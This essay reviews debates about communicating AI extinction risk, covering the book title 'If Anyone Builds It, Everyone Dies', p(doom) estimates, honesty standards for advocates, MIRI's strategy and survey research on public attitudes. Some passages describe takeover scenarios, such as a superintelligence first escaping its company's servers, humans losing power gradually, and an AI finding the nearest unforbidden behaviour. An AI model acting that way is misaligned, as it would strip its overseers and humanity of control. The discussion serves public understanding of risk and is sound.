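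Others accused Yudkowsky and Soares of wild overconfidence that would damage the credibility of everyone who worries about AI. Arnold saw no obvious mistakes in their reasoning. He liked that they often give several reasons for the same conclusion, so a reader who rejects three may still accept the fourth.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed with the book's thesis but thought the two were acting reasonably given their beliefs. He understood them to be defending a probability above 98%. He considered a claim of more than 20% "highly defensible" and thought it supported many of the same practical conclusions, but he thought it incredibly hard to show that the chance of survival is below 2% in a matter so complex and poorly understood. He expected thoughtful readers to reject the message for that reason. When Arnold asked which step he disputed, Nanda said that many seemed uncertain and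 that no single one was his real objection.

That is a legitimate answer, since small doubts add up. If an argument has six steps that must all be right, and a reader is 90% sure of each one given the steps before it, she should be only about 53% sure of the conclusion. Several reasons for one step can make that step more secure, but not the other five.

Greenblatt also worried that readers who look into whether AIs would really kill every last person, and find the case weak, may dismiss everything else in the book. Another commenter on *The title is reasonable* suspected that governments don't need such a high number. If US officials truly believed that AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, the commenter wrote, FBI agents would "rain out of the sky". This was a guess, and the commenter was tempted to commission a poll of national security officials to test it.

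Arnold sympathized most with people who feared that simple, eye-catching views would crowd out more careful ones. He suggested that anyone who believes "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" should argue for that in public. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this was hopeless because if sensational claims spread more easily, very few people would read the careful version. Arnold conceded in a footnote that careful writers are at a disadvantage, but he still thinks they should try.

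Arnold also thinks that timidity does more harm than sensationalism. Offhand, he could think of about five people concerned about existential risk who might have done real damage by being sensational, and a couple of hundred who he thought had done damage by trying not to sound weird. These numbers are his impressions. Another commenter objected that sensationalism can be a serious problem even if timidity is a worse one.

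In a tweet reproduced in the comments, Soares found it weird that people could give their own technology a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if somebody stopped them all. He would like critics who call him overconfident to say so too. This is a good point against an AI company head who worries in private and says little in public, but it doesn't answer Nanda's objection, which would be just as sound if Nanda also called for a halt.

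### A 1950s book about nuclear war

To show that a false title can still be a reasonable one, Arnold imagines a book from the 1950s called "Nuclear War would kill us all". He now believes that this title would have been wrong, because nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction. But he wouldn't have thought its authors unreasonable, especially if they had added that civilisation would be in ruins even if their models of nuclear winter turned out to be mistaken. People who corrected the models would have been doing useful work. People who gave the authors a hard time over the title would have been "obnoxious pedants". (Scientists developed those models only in the 1980s, but a writer in the 1950s could have worried about fallout instead.)

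The comparison works well for the most important decision, which was whether to avoid nuclear war. A government would have had overwhelming reason to avoid one whether it expected the war to kill everyone or half of humanity.

It works less well for other decisions. A family that believed nobody could survive a nuclear war would have seen no point in building a shelter or storing food. And people who hope AI will bring cures have a benefit to weigh against the danger, whereas hardly anybody expected great benefits from nuclear war.

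### Critics who reject the argument

Arnold lists four objections that he considers sophisticated enough to deserve a reply. Each is aimed at a different part of the book's case:

- An AI that was even slightly kind could spare people at little cost to itself. This is an argument against "everyone dies".
- AIs will probably be able to help with alignment, and waiting has dangers of its own. This is an argument against a complete shutdown.
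- Somewhat more advanced AIs could do research that teaches people how to align later ones. This is an argument against shutting down now.
- People can keep making a takeover harder, so there may be no sharp line between AIs that could defeat humanity and AIs that couldn't. This is an argument against treating "it" as a single thing.

Changing the verb in the title would answer only the objection about a slightly kind AI. The other objections would apply equally to a book called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Suffers".

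Greenblatt's main disagreement with the book is about alignment. He thinks people might align AIs just capable enough to take over safety research, and that those AIs could then align their successors. He rejects the book's thesis but is still very worried. In a rough calculation in the comments on *The title is reasonable*, he put the chance of failing to reach a safe handover at about 70% if companies spend their safety effort as he expects, though he later called one of his inputs too pessimistic.

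The blogger who put p(doom) at 2.6% rejects the thesis much more firmly. That figure comes from multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%

These are the chances that somebody builds superintelligence, that current methods fail to align it, that better methods fail too, that no near-disaster frightens people into shutting it down, and that it is able to kill or disempower everyone. But the title assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, which removes the first and third factors. It arguably removes the fourth as well, since an AI that people shut down early never becomes the "it" in the title. The remaining two give 30% × 80% = 24%. The blogger therefore disagrees with the title much less than 2.6% suggests, although 24% is still far from near-certainty.

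Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether present training methods work. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced people who use contraception. The blogger replies that evolution never tried to make anyone care about reproduction itself, whereas companies deliberately train AIs, in many different situations, to be friendly. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the training will still work when an AI becomes far more capable than its trainers.

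Another critic, commenting on the 2024 communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, put the chance of doom this century below 20%. The critic complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything that others could check before the disaster. Someone replied that we can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. A third commenter pointed out that climate scientists also forecast the climate in 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where to look for it. This objection is a strong reason to doubt the book's confidence, and changing the title would not answer it.

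Critics sometimes misread the book too. Shah, who hadn't read it but knew its arguments well, noticed that a review in the magazine *Asterisk* treated a rapid explosion in AI's intelligence as necessary for the disaster, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe. In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Shah suggested that the review's objection was easy to repair, because it isn't clear why the book's arguments should make anyone so confident without a very fast explosion. He expected the book's supporters to spot the mistake and miss the better objection.

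### Other ways to say it

Several other phrases could replace "everyone dies". More people could sign most of them, usually because they leave something out.

| Phrase | What a listener is likely to infer | What it leaves out | Who could sign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone dies" | Nobody will survive, and this is certain | The conditions and any chance of survival | People who are nearly sure of extinction |
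| "Everyone loses" | Nobody will benefit, as in a trade war | That people may die | Also people who expect survivors but are nearly sure of disaster |
| "AIs might violently take over the world" | Machines will fight a war against humans | Quiet or gradual loss of power, and how likely any of this is | Most people who take the danger seriously and expect violence |
| "Loss of control" | A serious accident or crisis, perhaps a temporary one | Death and permanence | Company heads, governments and most researchers |
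| "Existential risk" | Extinction | Which disaster the speaker means, and how likely it is | Almost anyone who thinks extinction or a permanent loss of potential is possible |
| "AI notkilleveryoneism" | A joke, or a prediction that AI will kill everyone | Futures in which people survive without power | In principle anyone who wants humanity to survive, but few officials would use the word |

Arnold suggested "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" as a title that more people worried about AI could have supported, though he admitted that it doesn't quite work. By his figures, the change would raise the chance that the title is true from 60% to 80%. Greenblatt could agree that humanity loses most of its future in an AI takeover. But he doesn't think that building superintelligence makes a takeover nearly certain, so he would probably still find the new title too strong. The new title also doesn't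 make clear to parents that their children might be killed.

"AIs might violently take over the world" makes clear who does what to whom, and "might" allows people with very different estimates of the risk to agree with it. But "violently" suggests a war that humans could win with enough soldiers and weapons. In Arnold's scenario, a superintelligence that turned against its makers would probably start by getting off the company's servers, and any war might come several steps later. A listener who expects fighting first could miss the period when people could still stop the takeover. The word also leaves out the concern of Kulveit and his colleagues, who fear that humans will lose power without any violence.

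"Loss of control" avoids the image of a war, and executives and UN diplomats are comfortable with it. Adding "permanent" would correct the impression that the crisis is temporary. Even then, some listeners would think of a company losing control of its product rather than humanity losing control of its future.

"Existential risk" also attracts wide support, partly because calling something a risk doesn't commit anyone to a probability. "Extinction risk" is more precise, and the 2023 statement showed that it can attract distinguished signatories too. MIRI speaks of risk when it asks its supporters to "normalize the subject of AI x-risk", but it wants policymakers to understand that misaligned superhuman AI "will kill everyone, including their children".

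"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a half-joking name for the work of preventing AI from killing everyone. People adopted it because "AI safety" had come to include much smaller problems, such as chatbots being rude. The name makes the minimum goal clear, but that goal would still be met if AI killed all but ten thousand people, or if it kept everyone alive but powerless forever.

One critic of the name "notkilleveryoneism" compared it to a campaign to stop Vladimir Putin from killing everyone in the United States. People would ask whether the campaigners expected him to do that, and the campaigners would have to say no, they were really worried about a war that might kill more than ten million people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the name of a goal needn't be a forecast. Nobody thinks the people who run a suicide helpline expect most of their callers to die. But the comparison is a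 good warning against attaching a probability to the name. Someone who says there is a 90% chance that "notkilleveryoneism" fails, and means a 90% chance of an AI takeover, has told listeners that everyone will probably die, which the speaker may not believe.

### Which style persuades people

Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the book and puts his own p(doom) below 25%, once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected organisations. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander observed that blunt and cautious advocates both sincerely believe what they say and don't want to change it for publicity. Each side also thinks its own style is better publicity. Cautious advocates think moderation keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear one.

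MIRI gives three reasons for its style. Many other organisations already make the diplomatic case, and some of their staff privately agree with MIRI but soften the message in public. Audiences have grown numb to ordinary political language and know when somebody is manipulating them. Finally, MIRI wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, and it thinks they will do so only if they hear "the full unvarnished message". It also admits that it is hard to measure how well its communication channels work.

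Each side believes its message is both the most honest and the most effective, which is convenient enough to be a little suspicious. In support of bluntness, Arnold says that Yudkowsky and Soares toned down their message for about eight years because people told them they were bad at publicity, and that they believe OpenAI started a dangerous race as a result. That may explain why they stopped being diplomatic, but it doesn't show that being blunt would have prevented the race.

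Arnold also suggests that the two styles could help each other, as Martin Luther King and Malcolm X may have done. If a moderate tells a minister that she wouldn't go as far as Yudkowsky but does want serious international coordination, her request sounds more reasonable by contrast. This works only if she is free to disagree openly with the title. Arnold asked readers not to "awkwardly distance" themselves from the book unless it really mattered, though he added that he didn't fully stand by this request.

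Greenblatt agrees with large parts of the book but said that, to be honest, he would have to add a caveat to any endorsement. He questioned whether a punchy title was worth that drawback, since many potential allies disagree with "everyone dies" but would still want to prevent a takeover. Another commenter on *The title is reasonable* offered the workaround of shortening the title to "IABI", which leaves out the part about everyone dying.

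## When the public message differs from the private belief

A person's public warning about AI may leave out what worries her most. She may stress death because her listeners care about their children, although she is mainly concerned with what becomes of the universe over the next billion years. Or she may talk about terrorists and fake videos, although human extinction frightens her more. People who work on AI safety have accused one another of both.

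Most of the accusations concern what speakers leave out and whether their public reasons are their real ones, while few concern outright lies.

### Four ways to mislead

Suppose a policy adviser believes there is a 40% chance that AI will kill everyone. She is meeting a senator who knows little about AI, and she wants him to support rules for the most powerful models.

| What she does | What she tells the senator |
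|---|---|
| Lies | "I'd put the chance of extinction below 1%." |
| Misleads by implication | "Plenty of serious people think extinction is science fiction." This is true, but she isn't one of them. |
| Omits | She discusses jobs and copyright and never mentions extinction. |
| Gives reasons that aren't her own | "We need these rules because terrorists could use AI to build a bioweapon." She believes this, but it isn't why she wants the rules. |

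In each case, the senator may leave thinking that the adviser isn't worried about extinction. People disagree about which of these cases are dishonest.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, Leahy and Gabe take a very strict view. They write that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever your intentions. By that definition, all four are lies. The researchers Huppert and Levine, as Chicago Booth reports, similarly call it dishonest to communicate "in a way that fosters false beliefs in others". But they treat lying as only one kind of dishonesty, alongside intentionally misleading people and dodging questions, which is closer to how most people use the word "lying". Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, are more lenient, writing that sneaky behaviour, such as failing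 to reveal the whole truth, doesn't always count as deception.

One reader of the Conjecture post thought its definition would count everyone as a liar. The reader takes iron supplements once a week, and people who aren't told this will wrongly assume the reader doesn't. The reader appealed to Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied what listeners infer from what a speaker chooses to mention. Nobody expects to hear about a stranger's supplements, so they infer nothing from the stranger's silence. But a senator who asks an AI expert what worries her does expect to hear about anything that might kill everyone. If she mentions no such danger, he will assume there is none.

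*On lies and liars*, a follow-up to the Conjecture post, describes a reader who defended omissions by citing the oath that witnesses take. The reader argued that if omissions were lies, the oath wouldn't need to include "the whole truth". That may be right about the word "lie", but courts require the whole truth because a witness can deceive a jury without saying anything false, so the oath is a poor defense of omissions.

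The bioweapons case is harder to judge. Another reader of the Conjecture post, who had talked to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating grants, guessed that most of those who cite AI-designed bioweapons do believe in the danger but worry more about an AI takeover. The reader didn't call this lying, because people in politics normally keep many of their beliefs to themselves. It would become a lie if somebody asked them directly about a takeover and they implied the risk was lower than they thought.

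Another commenter gave the example of a Senate hearing where Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, then listed measures that would help either way, such as independent testing and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought this answer didn't reflect Matheny's real views, and that answers like it leave people badly mistaken about what experts believe. Someone else thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

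The accusation depends on what Matheny privately believed, and the commenter had only an impression of that. "I don't know" is also an honest answer from someone who is very unsure. But it could mean "somewhere between 5% and 50%" or "I've never looked into it", and the senator had no way to tell which.

### The onion test

Messinger and Critch's *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* suggests that a person or organisation should be like an onion, with each layer hiding what is inside without misleading people about it. People who get to know you better should learn new facts, but the kind of fact shouldn't shock them. In one example, a man says that he usually keeps his health private. A friend who later learns about his diabetes and gout has no reason to complain, but a friend who learns that he deals cocaine does.

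The adviser could pass by telling the senator, "Bioweapons are one reason I want these rules, but I have bigger worries about AI that I'd be glad to discuss another time." If he later hears about her 40%, he may be alarmed, but she did tell him she had bigger worries. If she talked about bioweapons for an hour and never mentioned those worries, she would probably fail.

Whether the adviser fails the test also depends on what the senator expects. Messinger and Critch accept that people needn't announce what everyone takes for granted. A cynical senator who assumes that all advisers have hidden motives would be hard to shock. So this test of honesty is, strangely, easiest to pass where people trust each other least.

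A speaker can also pass this test and still choose her evidence selectively. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that people who say only true things still pick the ones that make them look good. The post compares this with a familiar problem in AI alignment, where an AI forbidden one bad behaviour tends to find the nearest one that its developers haven't forbidden. Someone who forbids herself false statements may likewise look for true ones that have the same effect.

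Suppose a campaigner knows ten good arguments, six for thinking that AI will be dangerous and four against. She says she will make the case for worry, and presents the six. She passes the onion test, because a listener who later comes across the other four shouldn't be shocked, having been told what kind of thing she was leaving out. But he still can't estimate the danger well, because he knows there are counterarguments but not how good they are.

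A reviewer of the onion test raised a related doubt. If someone says he keeps his finances private, some friends will guess that he is poor and others that he is rich. A friend who guessed he was poor and kept paying for his dinner may be annoyed to learn that he is rich. Similarly, if an official says she keeps her p(doom) private, her estimate might be 1% or 90%.

Always refusing to answer doesn't solve this either. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can consistently reply "I cannot confirm or deny that", because they would also have to say it whenever they could have had something to hide but didn't. An official who has always called the risk tiny and then declines to comment reveals that something has changed.

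Critch writes that he has used the onion model since 2008 and hasn't lied in that time. Messinger uses it more modestly, as a quick check on what would shock people if they found out. It works well for that, but it does less to ensure that listeners end up with the right probability. *Deep honesty* describes a more demanding ideal, in which you explain what you believe instead of trying to persuade people. The campaigner with ten arguments would fail that standard, even though she hid nothing about her aims.

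### Stressing death when the future matters more

Soares has been open about caring most about the distant future. In the 2023 comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he hadn't thought in great depth about whether AIs might keep some humans alive, because he was "mostly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful". The critic who had told him that most people care more about their families' lives than about distant galaxies was also worried by what he was telling the public. In outline, the critic argued:

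1. Soares, unlike most people, cares more about the galaxies.
2. If he tells people that AI will almost certainly kill them, they may support what he wants for the sake of the galaxies.
3. That makes the claim convenient for him, and people are apt to check convenient claims less carefully than inconvenient ones.
4. So it matters a great deal that he believes the claim because of the evidence.

One critic thought it was false that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and said it would be deceptive for people who shared this view to claim otherwise. The critic said climate activists similarly shouldn't claim that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone, but didn't accuse any real campaign of making such a claim.

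Soares replied that he wasn't misleading anyone. As far as he could see, every plausible future for humanity after such an AI takes over involves something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the Solar System with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. The critic thanked him for clarifying and said the remaining objections were to the substance of his argument.

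Soares believed what he said, so the charge of deception more or less lapsed, but the worry about convenient beliefs remained. Christiano argued that sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources, and Soares had already confirmed to him that he didn't think about this much. Someone who changes her career because Soares told her she was going to die might reasonably wish he had thought about it more.

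### MIRI's strategy and Greenblatt's complaint

MIRI explained its approach in two documents in 2024. In one, a strategy update, it announced that it would probably give policy and communications a higher priority than research (MIRI, 2024). It mentioned both outcomes when it explained that it thought researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent "human extinction and the loss of the future's potential value".

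The communications strategy that MIRI published a few months later concentrates on death. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, and until governments agree to one, it asks them to build an "off-switch", meaning the laws, agreements and controls needed to halt dangerous development. It mainly addresses policymakers, but also the general public and policymakers' advisers, especially those with experience in national security. It keeps talking to technical experts too, partly so that they hold it to a high standard.

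Several people had advised MIRI to stay well inside the Overton window, the range of opinions most people consider respectable, and to protect its credibility by not seeming weird. MIRI decided against this. It accepts that some people may dismiss it or stop inviting it for a while, but expects to keep a reputation for straight talking.

In a footnote to its communications strategy, MIRI writes that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human AI, because this would "squander a great deal of potential". MIRI wants humanity to build it once people know how to do so safely. A policymaker who read only the main text could easily think that MIRI wanted to ban the technology permanently. MIRI probably passes the onion test with readers who see the footnote.

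In a discussion of the strategy, Greenblatt doubted that MIRI's leaders firmly believed its central message. After talking to Soares in person and reading what both Soares and Yudkowsky had written, he thought they didn't put the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 75%. If they did, he would have considered it reasonable and honest to say that a takeover "will kill literally everyone".

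He also objected to how Soares and Yudkowsky defended the message. In his view, they adopted it because it was "linguistically nice" and then argued for it in posts that didn't seriously address the best counterarguments. When people raised those counterarguments, the two answered that they hadn't thought much about the topic and that it wasn't very important to them. But he had only conversations and a general impression as evidence of their private beliefs. One person replied that everything he had quoted was compatible with Soares and Yudkowsky thinking that everyone's death was very likely.

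Someone who works on MIRI's public outreach said they wouldn't feel comfortable saying "AI is going to kill everyone" if they gave even a 10% chance to a future in which humanity kept some small corner of the universe, but they considered that outcome far less likely. They agreed that there was "something weird" about making so many arguments about extinction while caring more about the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could eventually reach. They thought the topic might lead to deceptive communication in future, so they felt obliged to mention the cosmic endowment in public fairly regularly. Their concern about death was also sincere, because they found the thought of friends and family dying deeply upsetting in itself.

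The MIRI employee's standard is stricter than Greenblatt's. If a speaker thinks there is a 20% chance that some people survive, she may still say that AI will kill everyone by Greenblatt's standard, but she should not by the employee's. The employee would have been surprised if Soares put the chance of a small human population surviving at 10% or more, but was only guessing.

### What overstatement costs

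A speaker who sounds too certain risks other people's credibility as well as her own. One reader of MIRI's strategy update imagined MIRI telling everyone that alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then making progress, or seeming to. In that scenario, MIRI and people associated with it might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turns out to be wrong, people should trust it less and trust those who were right more. That is a fair answer when a speaker has stated her real confidence. But if she privately gave her forecast a 70% chance and publicly called it certain, she will lose more trust than she needed to if the forecast is wrong.

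Overstatement also keeps allies from giving their full support. Greenblatt has said he would have to attach a caveat to any endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Another researcher agreed with Soares that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their fears, but rejected the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and preferred to say that the threat is real and that society should do much more about it.

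Someone who broadly sided with people who put the risk at 25% couldn't honestly join in saying "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse. Iranian leftists similarly declared that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and had to go. They may have been right about the regime, but many outcomes could have followed, and they hadn't said which they wanted.

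A message only about death can also lead to laws that only prevent death. Suppose a government let companies release any AI that they could show wouldn't kill people. An AI that kept everyone comfortable but took permanent control of everything else would be legal, although Soares would regard the result as an enormous loss. If MIRI came to expect that people would survive but most of the future would go to waste, the MIRI employee would want it to change its message, even if the new message lost "some punchiness".

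People can also overstate their fears for social reasons. A sceptic on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, suspected that some members privately think the danger is nonsense and that, to be polite, they call it hard to predict but worryingly likely. Another sceptic on the forum felt that others had mostly ignored his arguments, but he hadn't felt massive pressure to hide his views.

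### Talking about bioweapons when the fear is extinction

Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, lists four problems with discussing lost jobs, terrorism or the water that data centres use when your real concern is superintelligence:

- It isn't honest, and people notice. Arguments that you consider secondary tend to sound slightly off, so listeners conclude that you are confused or hiding something.
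- It is probably unnecessary, because in his experience officials respond better to direct talk about superintelligence.
- It leads to the wrong remedies. Measures against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos, won't stop a company from building a superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to start with familiar dangers and work up to the unfamiliar one over many years.

Soares's best-known example is a dinner with an elected official, which he describes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the strongest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AIs would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, and he thought this could start in as little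 as three years.

Soares is more persuasive when he describes how people reacted to advance copies of his book. He recalls approaching only seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time to read it. A friend who had helped draft a California AI bill, and who thought Soares had been wrong to want it blunter, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their view of which opinions were acceptable in politics. But praising a book is much easier than voting for a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares wrote the essay, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly. These politicians seem to have been understating their beliefs as well.

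Soares also discusses the bill, SB 1047, which by his summary more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the message had failed, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary new industry. He asks why people would propose annual reports if they really thought that everyone was going to die.

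Soares accepts that the veto doesn't settle the argument, because he and his friend each saw it as support for what they already believed. A critic in the comments thought a tougher bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would have been less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this could be hindsight. The critic thought even the weak bill would have reduced the risk of a takeover. So they were partly arguing about whether to aim for a modest law now or for public understanding that might lead to a stronger law later.

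### The accusation of lying

Leahy and Gabe are much harsher. They say many people in AI safety privately believe that, in a saner world, all progress towards artificial general intelligence would already have stopped, and that unless it stops, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. In public, the same people endorse "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to build more powerful models only if it meets certain safety conditions.

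When people hide their support for a halt, they make it harder for others to call for one. Leahy and Gabe write that others have often told them they are a minority, because people who agree with them won't say so. Amodei used Anthropic's scaling policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Gabe call all this "lying for personal gain", because people do it to gain influence. They suggest that two leading organisations jointly announce that AI progress should stop, so that staff at AI companies can safely say the same.

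A commenter who was friendly with many of the people accused, and said so, replied that they don't hold the beliefs that the post attributes to them. The commenter gave some rough personal estimates, with a warning that they weren't well considered:

| What governments do | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate, with no particular measure assumed | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in scaling up AI in 2024 | 25% |
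| A good regulatory agency, with rules like the scaling policies, becomes law in 2024 | 5% |
| Countries jointly pause all AI progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

Someone with these estimates can sincerely say she prefers a good regulator to a pause by presidential order. But an international pause is still slightly better by these estimates, so the commenter could also say publicly that it would be the best outcome. The commenter agreed that it would be good for people to describe their ideal policy, but didn't think others should punish them for not doing so.

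Another reader objected to the phrase "personal gain". Most people wouldn't use it to describe someone who seeks influence to save humanity, even if she is overconfident about how she will use that influence. The objection is fair, and the accusation probably made it easier for people to ignore the post's argument about the effects of silence, even though that argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

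Organisations that want plain talk about extinction have sometimes campaigned on other subjects. The advocacy group ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes, and a critic complained that it made them sound like a much bigger problem than they are. A defender of the campaign asked which part of its material did that. ControlAI has since put extinction at the centre of its work. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, describes a plan he started at ControlAI to address extinction risks from superintelligence. He argues that most policymakers have never heard of these risks, while most AI policy organisations behave as though policymakers had heard the arguments and weren't convinced. If he is right, a campaigner who talks only about deepfakes leaves out what policymakers most need to learn.

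### The case for a softer message

The best case for a softer message comes from people who know how governments work. Congressional aides have little time and often judge a proposal by who brought it. The reader who had evaluated grants describes how newcomers can "poison the well". A few enthusiasts get meetings, misjudge what is politically possible and leave the staff thinking they are fools. An experienced group with a similar proposal then has to overcome that impression six months later. The reader thought this effect was real, and had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to serious worries about superintelligence.

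Partial measures can also be worth having for their own sake. Someone can campaign for fewer nuclear weapons without saying each time that world peace would be better. AI-designed bioweapons could kill many people even if no AI ever tries to take over, so a law against them isn't merely a pretext.

A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. This progress included government institutes that test AI, a draft European code of practice and export controls on chips. The staff member also thought that people who believe everyone will die should say so loudly, because lack of political will was the biggest obstacle. A critic replied tentatively that the quiet work may have done more harm than good. The critic said the export controls, for example, seemed to be driving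 an arms race between the United States and China.

A commenter on the Conjecture post drew a comparison with climate change. The commenter thought it helped when scientists said publicly that the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse particular solutions, such as shrinking the economy, did substantial harm. The commenter gave no evidence for either claim, but the distinction is useful because it suggests that experts should be open about how large they think the danger is, and needn't all demand the same policy. The commenter would press a magic button that stopped AI progress for 50 years, but doubted that a general pause would be good policy for real governments.

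OliviaJ describes in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* once holding much the same view as Leahy and Gabe. After moving to Washington, OliviaJ became more sympathetic to people who work with government, and the accusations of lying and cowardice felt "off". But OliviaJ still agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest.

The softer message can mislead officials even if each adviser has judged her own position correctly. Suppose fifty experts each put the risk of extinction above 10%, but each keeps quiet because she would look eccentric if she spoke alone, though none of them would if all fifty spoke. An official who consults them separately and hears nothing about extinction will conclude that experts aren't worried.

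Much of the disagreement disappears if advisers state their main fear and then ask for something modest. Soares says an adviser can be courageous, in his sense, and still tell a senator that they needn't agree to work together where their interests overlap. A reader of the Conjecture post suggested that organisations publish both their ideal policy and the one they are currently pushing for. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, a post about how to talk in Washington, would allow people to keep some thoughts and plans private, provided the public knows who is behind a campaign and what they are aiming for. A frank adviser may still lose access, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

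It also gives people a way to sign cautious joint statements honestly. An AI company employee who fears extinction can sign a letter that doesn't mention it, such as "Pacing the Frontier", without deceiving anyone if she also says under her own name what she expects. But if she tells a senator that the letter sums up her views, and he later learns that she puts the chance of everyone dying at 40%, he will have good reason to feel misled.

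## How audiences respond to each message

A warning about AI can have different effects on a person's attention, beliefs, trust and support for a policy. Suppose a man reads the headline "AI will kill everyone". It catches his attention, but he doesn't believe it, and it lowers his trust in the researcher who said it. He still tells a pollster that the government should test powerful AI models, because he worries about what chatbots say to his children. A study that measures one of these responses therefore provides little evidence about the others.

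In experiments so far, headlines about extinction have made people take that danger slightly more seriously, without consistently making them less worried about present harms. When asked which messages would move them to act, people chose those about jobs and children more often than those about extinction. No published experiment seems to compare messages about extinction directly with messages about permanent disempowerment.

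### Whether people mind losing the future

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. People who chose the second difference were treating extinction as "uniquely bad", since the last 20% of deaths mattered more to them than the first 80%.

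The main study had 1,251 British participants, who were each shown one of five versions at random. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added to the original wording a reminder that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the "utopia" version, any survivors would eventually enjoy a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. Schubert and his colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans, and repeated two versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

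| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. Every increase over the original wording was statistically significant in both public samples, except the increase for sterility in the United States.

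Parfit was right about the public. People who hear about a catastrophe think first of the victims, and by that measure 80% dying is nearly as bad as 100%. But many people care about the future once somebody mentions it, and a few sentences about it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. People who work on existential risk found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting (last column), so when they write warnings about AI, they may easily forget that their audience needs to be reminded of the future.

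These results don't show how people would judge an AI takeover that left everyone alive. The study compared extinction with a disaster from which humanity recovers, but permanent disempowerment allows no recovery. The utopia version also described a happy human world, which is easier to want than four billion galaxies, so listeners might not care about losing the galaxies.

### Bad, but not the top priority

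In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied how much people want to prevent extinction from any cause. They repeated one simpler question from the 2019 research, but not its ranking task. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two US samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction within 100 years would be bad. In the 2019 research, 78% of an American sample had called human extinction bad.

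How highly people prioritized reducing extinction risk depended heavily on how researchers asked. When 185 Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Respondents also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue.

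The participants didn't think extinction far-fetched. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But they thought the chance would have to be about 30% and 40% respectively before prevention became the top priority. (Many researchers who work on extinction would set the bar far lower.)

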